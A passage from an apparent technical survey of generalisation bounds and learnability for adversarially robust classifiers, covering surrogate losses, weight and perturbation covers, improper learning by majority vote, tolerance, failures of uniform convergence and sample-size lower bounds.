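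The √d factor for linear classifiers also appears for neural networks. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For networks whose layers' spectral norms have a product of at most r, Yin and colleagues show that the complexity of the worst signed scores is at least a constant times rε√(d/n), plus a term for the clean inputs. The known upper bound for clean inputs depends only logarithmically on dimension. As in the linear case, the lower bound applies to scores, not errors.

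One way to avoid needing the missing formula is to use a surrogate loss that is never below the worst-case loss but has a form that standard proofs can handle. The true worst-case risk is then at most the surrogate's risk, which is at most the surrogate's average on the sample plus an error term.

Khim and Loh build such a loss with what they call the tree transform, which lets the adversary choose a separate perturbation for each path from a first-layer neuron to the output. The best perturbation for a path shifts the first-layer neuron's input by ε times the norm of its weights, up or down depending on the signs of the later weights on the path. A network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons has a million such paths. A real attacker has to use one perturbation for all of them, so the surrogate loss is at least as large as the true adversarial loss.

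The proof assumes activations that never decrease, have a slope of at most 1 and map 0 to 0. Let α_j limit the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the jth matrix, and let L be the number of hidden layers. The complexity of the transformed scores is at most

$$\Big(\prod_{j\ge2}\alpha_j\Big)\big(\alpha_{1,F}B+\alpha_{1,q}\varepsilon\big)\frac{\sqrt{2L\log2}+1}{\sqrt n}$$

Here α_{1,F} limits the first matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and α_{1,q} limits the q-norm of each of its rows. For an ℓ∞ attack, q = 1. Dimension and width do not appear explicitly, but the row sums tend to grow with both.

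The surrogate can be very pessimistic. For example, if two hidden neurons both receive x and have output weights +1 and −1, they cancel, and the network outputs 0 under any attack. But the tree transform lets the adversary lower the first neuron's output and raise the second's, which gives a score of −2ε when x > ε and the label is +1.

Yin and colleagues use a different surrogate, from work by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. A score cannot change by more than ε times the largest ℓ₁ norm of its gradient. Finding that largest norm means choosing an on–off state for each hidden neuron and a direction for each pixel, which is a hard combinatorial problem. Replacing the products of these choices with the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix (a matrix M with xᵀMx ≥ 0 for every vector x) gives a problem that can be solved in polynomial time and whose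 answer is at least the true maximum.

Like ε‖w‖₁ in the linear case, the resulting penalty depends on the weights but not on the example, so the attack adds only 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n) to the margin. Here b₁ bounds the sum of the absolute first-layer weights, and b₂ bounds the sum of the lengths of the output weight vectors. The input dimension does not appear in the expression.

The main obstacle is the clean part of the same bound, which contains the factor 60 log(n) log(2d_max), where d_max is the largest layer size, counting the input. A large γ cannot compensate, because once γ exceeds every score difference the network can produce, every sampled example counts as an error. For inputs of equal length, d_max = 784 and n = 10,000, the clean part is at least 81 for every useful choice of γ. It falls below 1 only with about 300 million examples.

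As Xiao and colleagues object, surrogate bounds do not limit the gap between true and empirical worst-case risk. But a surrogate that is never lower than the worst-case loss still gives an upper bound on the true worst-case risk. The objection is stronger against a third surrogate, by Gao and Wang, which uses the loss under a single gradient step. That attack may miss the worst input, so a bound on the risk under it does not bound the risk under stronger attacks.

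### Covering the weights or the perturbations

Other proofs keep the true worst-case loss and approximate the class by a ζ-cover, a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within ζ of one of them. Dudley's integral bounds Rademacher complexity using the sizes of the covers for all ζ. Its proof adds up successively finer corrections, as in the earlier proof for mixtures.

In the version of their paper published in 2026, Xiao and colleagues cover the weights:

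1. For each layer, choose a finite grid of matrices such that every permitted matrix is close to one on the grid.
2. Replace a network's matrices with their neighbours on the grid. As described earlier, the worst-case losses of the two networks differ by no more than their ordinary losses on one shared permitted input.
3. On that input, change one layer at a time. The change in the output is at most the change in that layer's matrix, times the norms of the other layers, times the size of the input.
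4. Count the grid. Its logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of weights.

Let M_j limit the Frobenius norm of layer j, P be the number of weights and L the number of layers. For two classes, the ramp loss and activations with slope at most 1, the complexity of the worst-case losses is at most

$$\frac{24\,\kappa\,(B_r+\varepsilon)}{\gamma\sqrt n}\sqrt{P\log(3L)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{L}M_j$$

where r is the norm that limits the attack and B_r is the largest r-norm of an input. The factor κ is 1 when r ≤ 2 and √d for ℓ∞ attacks. If the M_j limit row sums of absolute weights instead, κ disappears. For L layers of width m, √P is about m√L. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (B_r + ε)∏M_j/√n on the complexity of the worst signed scores, by reduction to the linear case. The factor m√(L log L) therefore remains between the upper and lower bounds.

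This was the first bound on the true worst-case loss for networks of any depth, but a union bound over networks with 8-bit weights also covers worst-case losses and needs far fewer examples. Raising γ above the largest possible score gives no benefit, so the complexity term is at least 48√(P log(3L)/n). For two layers, this term can fall below 1 only with more than 4,100 examples per weight, while the union bound needs about three. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that norm-based bounds tend to be far too large in practice, exceeding 10⁹ for the VGG image networks they trained on CIFAR-10.

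With more than two classes, the same method gives a bound twice as large. The bound has no separate factor of K, the number of classes, but K still enters it as the width of the last layer.

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) cover the perturbations instead. According to *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), this approach replaces the infinite set of permitted perturbations with a finite grid C, so fine that the loss barely changes between neighbouring grid points. Each clean example then becomes |C| fixed inputs, and the standard proofs apply to all of them. How fine the grid must be depends on how fast the loss can change with the input.

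As with the finite sets of versions counted earlier, the bound depends on |C| only through its logarithm. But a grid with ten values for each of 784 pixels has 10⁷⁸⁴ points, and the logarithm of that is about 1,800. This logarithm grows in proportion to the dimension, and it also depends on the depth, which affects how fine the grid must be. *Bridging the Gap* estimates that the argument multiplies the bound by at least a factor of order √(Ld).

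### The claim to match the standard bound

*Bridging the Gap* claims a bound for the true worst-case loss, not a surrogate, that matches the best known bound for clean inputs. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved the clean bound in 2017. Let s_j limit the spectral norm of layer j and a_j the sum of its absolute weights. For activations of slope at most 1, a loss of slope 1/γ and logarithms left out, the gap is at most of order

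$$\frac{\tilde B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L s_j\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^L\Big(\frac{a_j}{s_j}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

plus the usual confidence term. The only difference from the clean bound is that B̃, the largest Euclidean length of an attacked input, replaces B.

The improvement over a grid of weights comes from Maurey's sparsification lemma. A matrix whose absolute entries sum to a is a weighted average of matrices with a single nonzero entry, ±a. Averaging k of these drawn at random approximates the original matrix well, as short averages did for mixtures of classifiers. There are only 2dm such matrices of size m × d, so the logarithm of the number of possible averages is at most k log(2dm), which grows only logarithmically with width and dimension.

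The lemma normally approximates a matrix's effect on fixed inputs, whereas attacked inputs depend on the network. Xiao, Sun and their co-authors therefore require a uniform cover, a finite set of matrices that works for every permitted input. Their definition lets the choice of neighbouring matrix vary with the input, but the layer-by-layer proof needs one choice for all inputs. This stronger property can be achieved with one extra logarithmic factor. Averaging about a² log(m + d)/η² building blocks can give a matrix within η of the original in spectral norm, so the error is small on every input of bounded length. The claimed bound therefore holds up to logarithmic factors.

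For ℓ∞ attacks, B̃ can be as large as B + √d ε, which reintroduces a dependence on √d. This often matters little for images, because their Euclidean norm also grows like √d. A CIFAR-10 image with all values at 0.5 has norm 27.7, and an attack of size 8/255 adds at most 1.7, or 6%.

The robust bound matches the first version of the clean bound. The second version replaces the sum of absolute weights with a sum of row or column lengths, which can be smaller by a factor of up to √d when the weights are spread evenly. Xiao and colleagues call the distinction relatively minor, but for 784 inputs the factor could be 28. They also conclude that standard and robust generalisation have nearly identical complexity, but two matching upper bounds do not establish this, since either could be far above the gap it bounds.

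### Moving the distribution instead of the inputs

Tu, Zhang and Tao (2019), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, treat the attack as a change to the data distribution. If we move every clean example to its worst permitted version, we get a new distribution whose ordinary risk equals the worst-case risk on the original. No example moves further than ε, so the new distribution is within ε of the original in Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The worst-case risk is therefore at most the largest ordinary risk over all distributions within ε of the original.

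This leads to a bound that we can also check directly. For every λ ≥ 0,

$$R_{\text{ex}}(h)\le\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(h(x'),y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|\big)\Big]$$

because a permitted x' has ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε. The supremum now runs over all inputs, with a charge for distance instead of a hard limit. If two classifiers have ordinary losses within ζ of each other on every input, their suprema are also within ζ, so a cover of the ordinary losses serves for the attacked ones. Tu and colleagues bound the risk through such covers, under a mild condition on how fast the loss can rise as an input moves, and apply the result to support vector machines and deep networks.

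The drawback of the Wasserstein bound is that it allows a stronger adversary, who only has to keep the average distance within ε and so can leave 90% of the inputs alone and move the rest by 10ε. Khim and Loh show the effect for linear classifiers with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩). The Wasserstein bound adds a penalty of ε‖w‖_q to the average clean loss. Their bound multiplies this penalty by the fraction of sampled examples whose hinge loss is positive under attack. If ε‖w‖_q is 0.5 and the fraction is 10%, the Wasserstein penalty is 0.5 and theirs is 0.05.

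### A class that contains its own worst cases

More and colleagues compare complexity with and without an attack for a class of functions defined without reference to layers or weights. The class contains all Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1, where Lipschitz means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. The loss is squared error, with labels also between −1 and 1. The adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ.

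For such a function f, let f⁺(x) and f⁻(x) be the highest and lowest values that the adversary can reach from x. Both are Lipschitz with the same constant as f. Shifting two inputs by the same permitted vector preserves the distance between them, so the values of f at the shifted points differ by at most the Lipschitz constant times that distance. The same bound holds after taking the maximum or minimum over shifts. As noted earlier, the worst squared error is the larger of the clean errors of f⁺ and f⁻, so the complexity of the worst-case losses is at most twice that of the clean losses and at most eight times that of the functions. Neither bound involves the attack size ρ.

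Networks of a given size do not have this property, because the function that maps each input to the highest value within its reach is generally not another network of that size. The Lipschitz class is so large that even its clean complexity falls too slowly to be useful in high dimensions. For d ≥ 3, the bound of More and colleagues falls as n^(−1/d). Halving that factor requires eight times as many examples when d = 3, and 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many for an MNIST image.

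More and colleagues also show when the gap has to be large. If the labels contain noise of variance σ² and f has an average clean training error of R̂₀, the gap is at least σ² − (√R̂₀ + Kρ)², where K is the Lipschitz constant. With σ² = 0.25, R̂₀ = 0.04 and Kρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. This is because a smooth function that fits noisy labels well on the clean training inputs also fits them well on the attacked ones, but no function can predict the noise in new labels.

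### Paraphrases

None of these norms describes a change of wording. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies an attacker who rewords a text to fool a classifier. A second language model, the proxy, is used to check whether the meaning has stayed the same. Each model represents a text as a vector, called its embedding, and a rewording is permitted if it moves the proxy's embedding by at most η. The classifier applies a linear rule, with weights w and a constant b, to its own embedding z(x) of a text x.

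Text is discrete, so the analysis uses a local approximation with q continuous directions of rewording. Let J_M and J_P be the matrices that give the rates at which the classifier's and the proxy's embeddings change along these directions. Maximising the change in score subject to the proxy's limit gives a worst signed score of

$$y\big(\langle w,z(x)\rangle+b\big)-\eta\sqrt{w^\top S(x)\,w},\qquad S(x)=J_M(J_P^\top J_P)^{-1}J_M^\top$$

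This has the same form as y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁, except that the penalty now differs between texts. It is large where the classifier is sensitive to rewordings that barely change the proxy's output. If a change in some direction has no effect on the proxy's output, J_PᵀJ_P has no inverse and the penalty can be infinite.

Because the penalty varies, the random signs no longer add up to a single factor s. The square root is the length of a vector with up to q components, each of which can contribute to the correlation with the signs. For ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, the attack therefore adds a term of order ηW√(τ/n) to the complexity, where τ is an upper bound on the trace of S(x), the sum of its sensitivities over all directions. The embedding dimension does not appear in this term. With 50 directions of sensitivity at most 4, we can take τ = 200, and for η = 0.1, W = 1 and n = 10,000 the term is 0.014 times an unspecified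 constant. A bound on the largest sensitivity alone would not be enough, because it does not account for the number of directions.

The guarantee covers only the choice of w and b. The embeddings must be fixed without using the sample, and the result applies to the linear approximation, whose error grows roughly as η². A search over actual paraphrases can prove a classifier vulnerable by finding one that changes its answer. If the search finds none, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari can infer approximate robustness when the candidates cover the permitted region densely, but the number of random candidates needed grows exponentially with q. For a fixed w and b, the linear approximation requires less searching, because it is enough to cover the single direction of rewording that moves the score fastest towards the opposite answer, relative to the change in the proxy's embedding.

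### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out logarithms of n. All the explicit bounds for deep networks also contain a product of layer norms, which can grow exponentially with depth. A dash means the quantity does not apply.

| Bound | Class | Attack | Input dimension d | Depth L | Width m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Linear, ‖w‖_p ≤ W | ℓ∞ | d^(1/q) in the added term | – | – |
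| Khim and Loh | Linear, ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | Euclidean | None | – | – |
| Khim and Loh, tree transform | Networks with limited row sums | Any norm | Only through norms | √L | Only through norms |
| Yin and colleagues, semidefinite surrogate | One hidden ReLU layer | ℓ∞ | log d | Fixed | log m |
| Xiao and colleagues, cover of the weights | Networks with limited Frobenius norms | Any norm | √d for ℓ∞, and d counts as a layer width | √(L log L) | m |
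| Mustafa and colleagues, cover of the perturbations | Networks | Norm-bounded | √d | L² | log m |
| Xiao and colleagues, uniform cover | Networks with limited spectral norms and weight sums | Any bounded set | log d, and √d ε within B̃ for ℓ∞ | L^(3/2) | log m |
| Tu and colleagues, transport | Any class with a finite cover | Norm-bounded | Set by the cover | Set by the cover | Set by the cover |
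| More and colleagues | Lipschitz functions, squared loss | Euclidean | Falls only as n^(−1/d) | – | – |
| Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari | Linear rule on a fixed embedding | Paraphrases, linearised | None for the embedding, √q for q directions | – | – |

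## Where uniform convergence must fail

A vacuous bound may be loose, with a true gap far smaller than the margin, so it does not show that learning is hard. A stronger claim is that uniform convergence fails, meaning that on most samples some classifier in H has a large gap between its true and empirical risks. The strongest claim is that learning is impossible, meaning that no rule can find a classifier close to the best in H from that many examples.

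For ordinary classification with two labels, a class is learnable on every data distribution exactly when uniform convergence holds, and minimising the empirical risk is then enough to learn it. For worst-case risk, a class can be learnable even when uniform convergence fails.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro prove this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), with the class of VC dimension 1 used earlier to show why the factor of log k can be unavoidable. Each input has one version for every set A, and h_A outputs −1 only on version A of the inputs in A. This time there are 3m inputs, all labelled +1, and each A contains exactly m of them, so the adversary can fool h_A on those m inputs but not on any of the other 2m.

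Now choose A at random, without telling the learner, and let the data distribution be uniform on the 2m inputs outside A. The classifier h_A has a worst-case risk of 0. A proper learner, which must output a member of H, sees m examples and picks some h_B. It can choose B to avoid the sampled inputs, but it cannot tell which of the unseen inputs belong to A. At least half of the unseen inputs lie outside A, so on average B contains at least m/2 inputs outside A. Each of these has probability 1/(2m), so the expected worst-case risk of h_B is at least 1/4.

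Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro deduce from this that for some A the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The probability is in fact at least 1/3, because h_B fails on at most m of the 2m possible inputs, so its risk never exceeds 1/2.

Uniform convergence fails on the same samples. At least m of the possible inputs are missing from the sample. If B consists of m such inputs, h_B has empirical risk 0 and true risk 1/2.

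With a large enough sample, the learner would see all 2m inputs and could identify A. The proof therefore combines one such block of inputs and classifiers for each m, so that no sample size is enough for the whole class. Each block's classifiers output −1 on the clean inputs of all the other blocks, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier from the wrong block. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, and a proper learner with n examples fails on the block with m = n.

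The proof uses an ordinary attack that moves each input by up to a fixed distance, which is enough because even a small ball has room for all the versions. But the class is contrived, and the 2019 paper left open whether practical neural networks have the same problem.

This is consistent with the bound for finite classes. A single block has as many classifiers as there are ways to choose m inputs from 3m, so log|H| is about 1.91m. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give a margin of 0.98 with 1,000 examples, where the largest gap is 0.5. With 100,000 examples, the margin is 0.098 and the largest gap is about 0.056. The margin is less than twice the largest gap in both cases, so the bound is not very loose. The combined class is infinite, so the finite-class theorem does not cover it.

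### Learning by majority vote

All the labels in this example are +1, so the constant classifier +1 has a worst-case risk of 0. It does not belong to H, but an improper learner can reach it by voting. Only one classifier in a block gets any given version wrong, so a majority vote of three classifiers from that block is right on every version.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro show that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the adversary's options. When some classifier in H has a worst-case risk of 0, the algorithm runs as follows:

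1. For every small subset of the training examples, with a size of order VC(H), find a classifier in H that withstands the attack on the whole subset. These classifiers are the candidates.
2. List every permitted version of every training example. Group the versions on which all candidates make the same mistakes, and keep one from each group. This leaves a finite list even if the versions are infinite in number.
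3. Run boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the versions that earlier choices got wrong and adds a candidate with a weighted error below 1/3. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen candidates are right on each version.
4. Keep a small random selection of the chosen candidates whose majority vote is still right on every version.

The final vote depends on only k of the training examples, those in the subsets behind the selected candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, its worst-case risk satisfies

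$$R_{\text{ex}}\le\frac{k\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n-k}$$

The proof starts with a fixed choice of k examples. The vote built from them does not depend on the other n − k examples, so those can serve as a test set. A vote with risk above ε makes no errors on this set with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−k), and a union bound covers the n^k ways to choose the k examples. With k = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the risk is 0.093. The proof does not compare true and empirical risks across all of H, so the failure of uniform convergence does not affect the bound.

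The number k is of order VC(H)·VC*(H), where the dual VC dimension VC* is the size of the largest set of classifiers that inputs can split in every possible way. The required sample is of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)\,\mathrm{VC}^*(H)}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)\,\mathrm{VC}^*(H)}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

If no classifier in H is perfect, ε² replaces ε in the denominators and the first term gains further logarithms. The dual dimension VC* is of the same order as VC for linear classifiers, but in general it can be exponentially larger, up to 2,047 for a class of VC dimension 10. The 2019 paper left open whether a linear dependence on VC(H) was possible, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's algorithm has since achieved the optimal rate in the VC dimension.

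The voting algorithm shows that learning is possible, but it needs too much computation to run at scale. Its first step alone takes about n^VC(H) searches for a robust classifier, which is 10⁴⁰ searches when the VC dimension is 10 and there are 10,000 examples.

### When the adversary must commit

Theorem 2.2 of Montasser, Shao and Abbe shows that proper learning need not become easier when the adversary has to use the same transformation on every input. In their construction, T contains one transformation t_A for each set A of m inputs, and t_A sends every input to its version A. Against h_B, the transformation t_B causes all m possible errors at once. The fixed-transformation risk of every classifier in the block therefore equals its per-example risk, and a proper learner with m examples again has an expected risk of at least 1/4.

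The class H has VC dimension 1, but the composed class H∘T has VC dimension at least m. In this construction every proper learner needs a sample of order VC(H∘T), which matches the upper bound. This sample size is also consistent with the bound for finite sets of transformations, which grows with VC(H) + log|T|, since log|T| is again about 1.91m. The 2019 theorem gives a single class for which no sample size is enough, whereas this one gives a new class for each m.

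Montasser, Shao and Abbe leave open whether improper learners could learn from less data. The 2019 theorem gives a partial answer. Suppose T is countable and some classifier in H has a fixed-transformation risk of 0. That classifier errs with probability 0 under each transformation, so the probability that at least one transformation causes an error is also 0. Its per-example risk is therefore 0, and the voting algorithm applies, with a sample size that does not depend on T. This argument fails when the best fixed-transformation risk is positive, because the best per-example risk can then be much higher.

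### Averaging over transformations

Another way to restore uniform convergence is to weaken the adversary. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) does this by having the adversary draw a transformation at random from a fixed distribution. The loss is a function of p with slope at most L, where p is the probability that the drawn transformation of a given clean example causes a given classifier to err. One such loss is min(p/ρ, 1), which has L = 1/ρ. A small ρ makes this loss strict, since it reaches 1 once p reaches ρ.

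The contraction lemma removes the outer function at the cost of a factor L. What remains is the complexity of an average over transformations, which is at most the average of the complexities under each transformation separately. Under a single transformation, the classifiers just label n transformed inputs, so the VC dimension of H bounds the complexity. The resulting sample size is of order

$$\frac{L^2\,\mathrm{VC}(H)\log(L/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

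and minimising the empirical loss over H is enough. Finite VC dimension is not even necessary. In an extreme case, the random transformation replaces every input with the same kind of noise, so a classifier's loss depends only on the label, however rich the class.

With k equally likely transformations and ρ = 1/k, the weaker adversary's loss, min(p/ρ, 1), equals the worst-case loss, because a single harmful transformation makes p at least 1/k. But the sample size then grows roughly as k², compared with log k from counting labellings. With infinitely many transformations, no positive ρ recovers the worst-case loss in general.

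Raman and colleagues show that the limit on the slope is necessary by studying the loss that is 1 if p exceeds ρ and 0 otherwise. For every ρ with 0 ≤ ρ < 1, they construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn, even when the adversary adds uniform random noise from a ball. Each classifier can fail on exactly a share ρ of an input's perturbations, so a small increase in that share changes the loss from 0 to 1. These small increases replace the isolated versions in the 2019 construction.

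Learning becomes possible again if the learner only has to match the best classifier at a stricter level ρ* < ρ. Let ℓ₁ be the loss with threshold ρ and ℓ₂ the loss with threshold ρ*, and put between them a loss ℓ′ that rises in a straight line from 0 at ρ* to 1 at ρ. Uniform convergence holds for ℓ′. Write R₁, R′ and R₂ for the three risks, let ĥ minimise the empirical version of R₂, and let h* minimise R₂ itself. With high probability,

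$$R_1(\hat h)\le R'(\hat h)\le\hat R'(\hat h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le\hat R_2(\hat h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le\hat R_2(h^*)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le R_2(h^*)+\varepsilon$$

The learner never has to compute ℓ′. The slope of ℓ′ is 1/(ρ − ρ*), so if the distance between the two levels is halved, the learner needs about four times as many examples.

The same argument applies to a learner who minimises the usual empirical worst-case risk. Given a sample of order VC(H)/(ρ²ε²), up to logarithms, the probability that a new example is vulnerable to more than a share ρ of the transformations is at most the best worst-case risk in H plus ε. The 2019 counterexample is consistent with this bound because the classifier that a proper learner picks there is wrong on only one version of each vulnerable input. Random noise would almost never produce that version, but an attacker who searches would still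 find it.

### Competing against a stronger attack

Tolerance keeps the worst-case adversary and changes the benchmark. In the definition used by *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), the learner faces one set of perturbations but only has to match the best classifier in H under a larger set. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, use balls of radius r for the attack and (1 + γ)r for the benchmark. Their compression algorithm needs a sample of order

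$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{VC}(H)\log(1+1/\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms. Here d is the doubling dimension, meaning that 2^d balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball. In ordinary space it is of the same order as the number of coordinates. At the time, nobody knew a bound without tolerance that was polynomial in the VC dimension.

They also analyse a variant of a popular practical method that perturbs inputs at random and smooths the predictions. Its sample size has a factor of (1 + 1/γ)^O(d). For 784 pixels and γ = 0.1, taking the exponent to be just d gives 11⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁸¹⁶, while the compression bound has a factor of about 1,900 in its place.

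Tolerance alone does not guarantee that a proper learner succeeds. In the 2019 construction, we can place all the versions within r of their originals and keep the larger balls separate. Every classifier then has the same risk at both radii, and a proper learner fails as before. Smoothing helps by removing isolated errors, but the smoothed classifier may lie outside H. Raman and colleagues recover proper learning by requiring that every error within the adversary's reach belongs to a whole ball of errors within the larger set. A finite grid of perturbations is then enough to detect every error, and the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the grid's size. Linear classifiers under norm-bounded attacks satisfy this condition.

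### The objection from deep learning

The 2019 theorem on proper learners concerns a worst-case choice of distribution. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) consider a setting with no adversary and ask whether uniform convergence can explain why one training algorithm does well on one distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can fail to explain this, even though learnability on every distribution requires it.

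To make the uniform convergence bound as tight as possible, they leave out a fraction δ of all possible samples and shrink H to the classifiers that the algorithm produces on the rest. Any smaller class would exclude some classifier that training might return. They then construct an example in which even this class has a gap close to 1.

Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is a Gaussian vector in D dimensions, with D much larger than n and an average squared length of 32. Training starts from zero weights and takes one step that raises the signed score of every example. The resulting weights are 2nu on the signal part and, on the noise part, the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label yᵢ.

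On a new input, the signal contributes exactly 4 to the signed score. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), or 0.5 if D = 4,000n, so the classifier is almost never wrong. On a training input, the noise adds about 32 because the classifier has memorised it, which makes the score about 36. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the same classifier's score falls to about 4 − 32 = −28, and it gets all n altered examples wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered sample is exactly as likely as the original. Leaving out a fraction δ of the samples therefore removes at most a fraction 2δ of the pairs formed by a sample and its altered version.

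This is a failure of two-sided uniform convergence, because the empirical risk on the altered sample is far above the true risk. A guarantee only needs to limit how far the true risk exceeds the empirical risk, and every classifier in the reduced class has a true risk near 0. The largest such excess, Φ(S), is therefore tiny, and so is its expectation. The McDiarmid proof still gives a vacuous bound because its ghost-sample step replaces this expectation with twice the Rademacher complexity, and that complexity is nearly 1/2. It is this large because, for any random signs, we can reverse the noise in only the examples with a plus and train on the result. The resulting classifier is wrong on exactly the original examples with a plus, so its errors match the signs perfectly.

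Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not rule out one-sided bounds, but they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. Restricting H to classifiers with low true risk would be circular, since the bound is supposed to establish that the true risk is low. Nagarajan and Kolter also do not rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

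Their experiments suggest that real networks have a related problem. When they trained five-layer networks on MNIST with a batch size of 1, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while two norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, four times as much data would nearly halve the error but multiply the bounds by about 2.6 or more. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

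They also trained a wide two-layer network to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. It did well on new points, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got every one wrong.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019), one of two main replies, accepts that uniform convergence fails for such classifiers, but bounds the risk through a surrogate, a related classifier from a better-behaved class. In the linear example, an obvious surrogate sets the noise weights to zero. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's risk, and a separate calculation bounds the difference between the two classifiers. The paper applies this method to linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the surrogate is the model that training would have produced from labels without noise. The method requires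 a suitable surrogate, and uniform convergence explains only part of the result.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, trace the failure on the spheres to the size of the network's output bias. In their model of infinitely wide networks, moving a training point to the other sphere multiplies its score by the ratio of the radii and adds a constant that depends on this bias. If the bias is small, the score keeps its sign even though the label has changed. A larger bias or enough data removes the effect. They conclude that the failure on the spheres is not evidence of a deeper problem with neural networks. Their explanation does not apply to the linear construction.

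### The same construction under attack

In the linear example, two-sided uniform convergence also fails for worst-case risk. The weight vector has length 6√n, so an attack that moves each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε can lower every signed score by 6ε√n, which is 1.5 for ε = 1/(4√n). New inputs still score about 2.5, so the true worst-case risk stays close to 0, but the classifier gets every example with reversed noise wrong. Two-sided uniform convergence also fails for the fixed-transformation risk, where the adversary adds the same vector to every input. That risk is no larger than the per-example risk, and the reversed examples are wrong even if the vector is zero.

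Under a larger attack, with ε = 1/√n, every signed score falls by 6. Training inputs still have a score of about 30, but new inputs drop from 4 to −2. The empirical worst-case risk is therefore 0 and the true worst-case risk is nearly 1, although the classifier makes almost no errors on unaltered inputs. A tighter bound could not help, because the two risks actually differ by nearly 1. Learning is still possible, since a classifier that ignores the noise withstands any attack smaller than 2/√n. Adversarial training would not prevent the failure if it took the same single step on the whole sample, because no perturbation does any harm when all weights are zero, so the step would be the same.

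### Sample sizes that no learner can beat

A lower bound shows that learning itself requires more data only if it covers every learning rule, including improper ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove such a bound in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two Gaussian classes in d dimensions. Ordinary learning takes a number of examples that doesn't grow with d, while learning to withstand small changes to every coordinate takes at least on the order of √d/log d examples.

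A simple learner shows where the √d comes from. Let the two clouds have centres θ and −θ, where every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and let the noise in each coordinate have standard deviation σ = d^(1/4)/2. For d = 10,000, σ is 5. The learner multiplies each input by its label and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. With one example, its error rate on unaltered inputs is below 0.1%. But the weights are mostly noise, and an attack that changes each coordinate by up to 0.5 can exploit the noise in every weight, so the worst-case error is almost 100%. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise enough to bring the worst-case error down to about 0.5%. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to σ², and therefore to √d.

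The lower bound applies to this family of distributions and to learners given only labelled data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the worst-case risk into one term for ordinary errors and another for predictions that change under attack. Estimating the second term requires no labels, so unlabelled inputs can supply much of the extra data.

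Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, obtain lower bounds on how far the worst-case risk exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error when the adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to r. These bounds match what a classifier achieves, up to constant factors. They assume only that the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input, that inputs with almost evenly balanced labels are rare, and that the inputs are spread over the whole unit cube. They do not assume Gaussian clouds or a limited class H.

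When the label probabilities change at a limited rate and the share of inputs within s of an even balance is at most proportional to s, the best achievable excess over such distributions is of order

$$n^{-2/(2+d)}+r$$

With d = 10, the first term is n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. If r = 0.1, the two terms are equal at about a million examples, ignoring constants, and after that more data brings little improvement.

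The second term would remain even if the learner knew the distribution exactly. Where the more likely label changes between neighbouring regions, a classifier can either ignore the change and be wrong on one side, or follow the change, in which case the adversary can push inputs within r of the boundary to the other side.

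## Measured gaps and computed bounds

Adversarial training usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the input in small steps to raise the loss and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Yin and colleagues cite a ResNet, a common type of image network, that after PGD training reached about 96% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on attacked test images.

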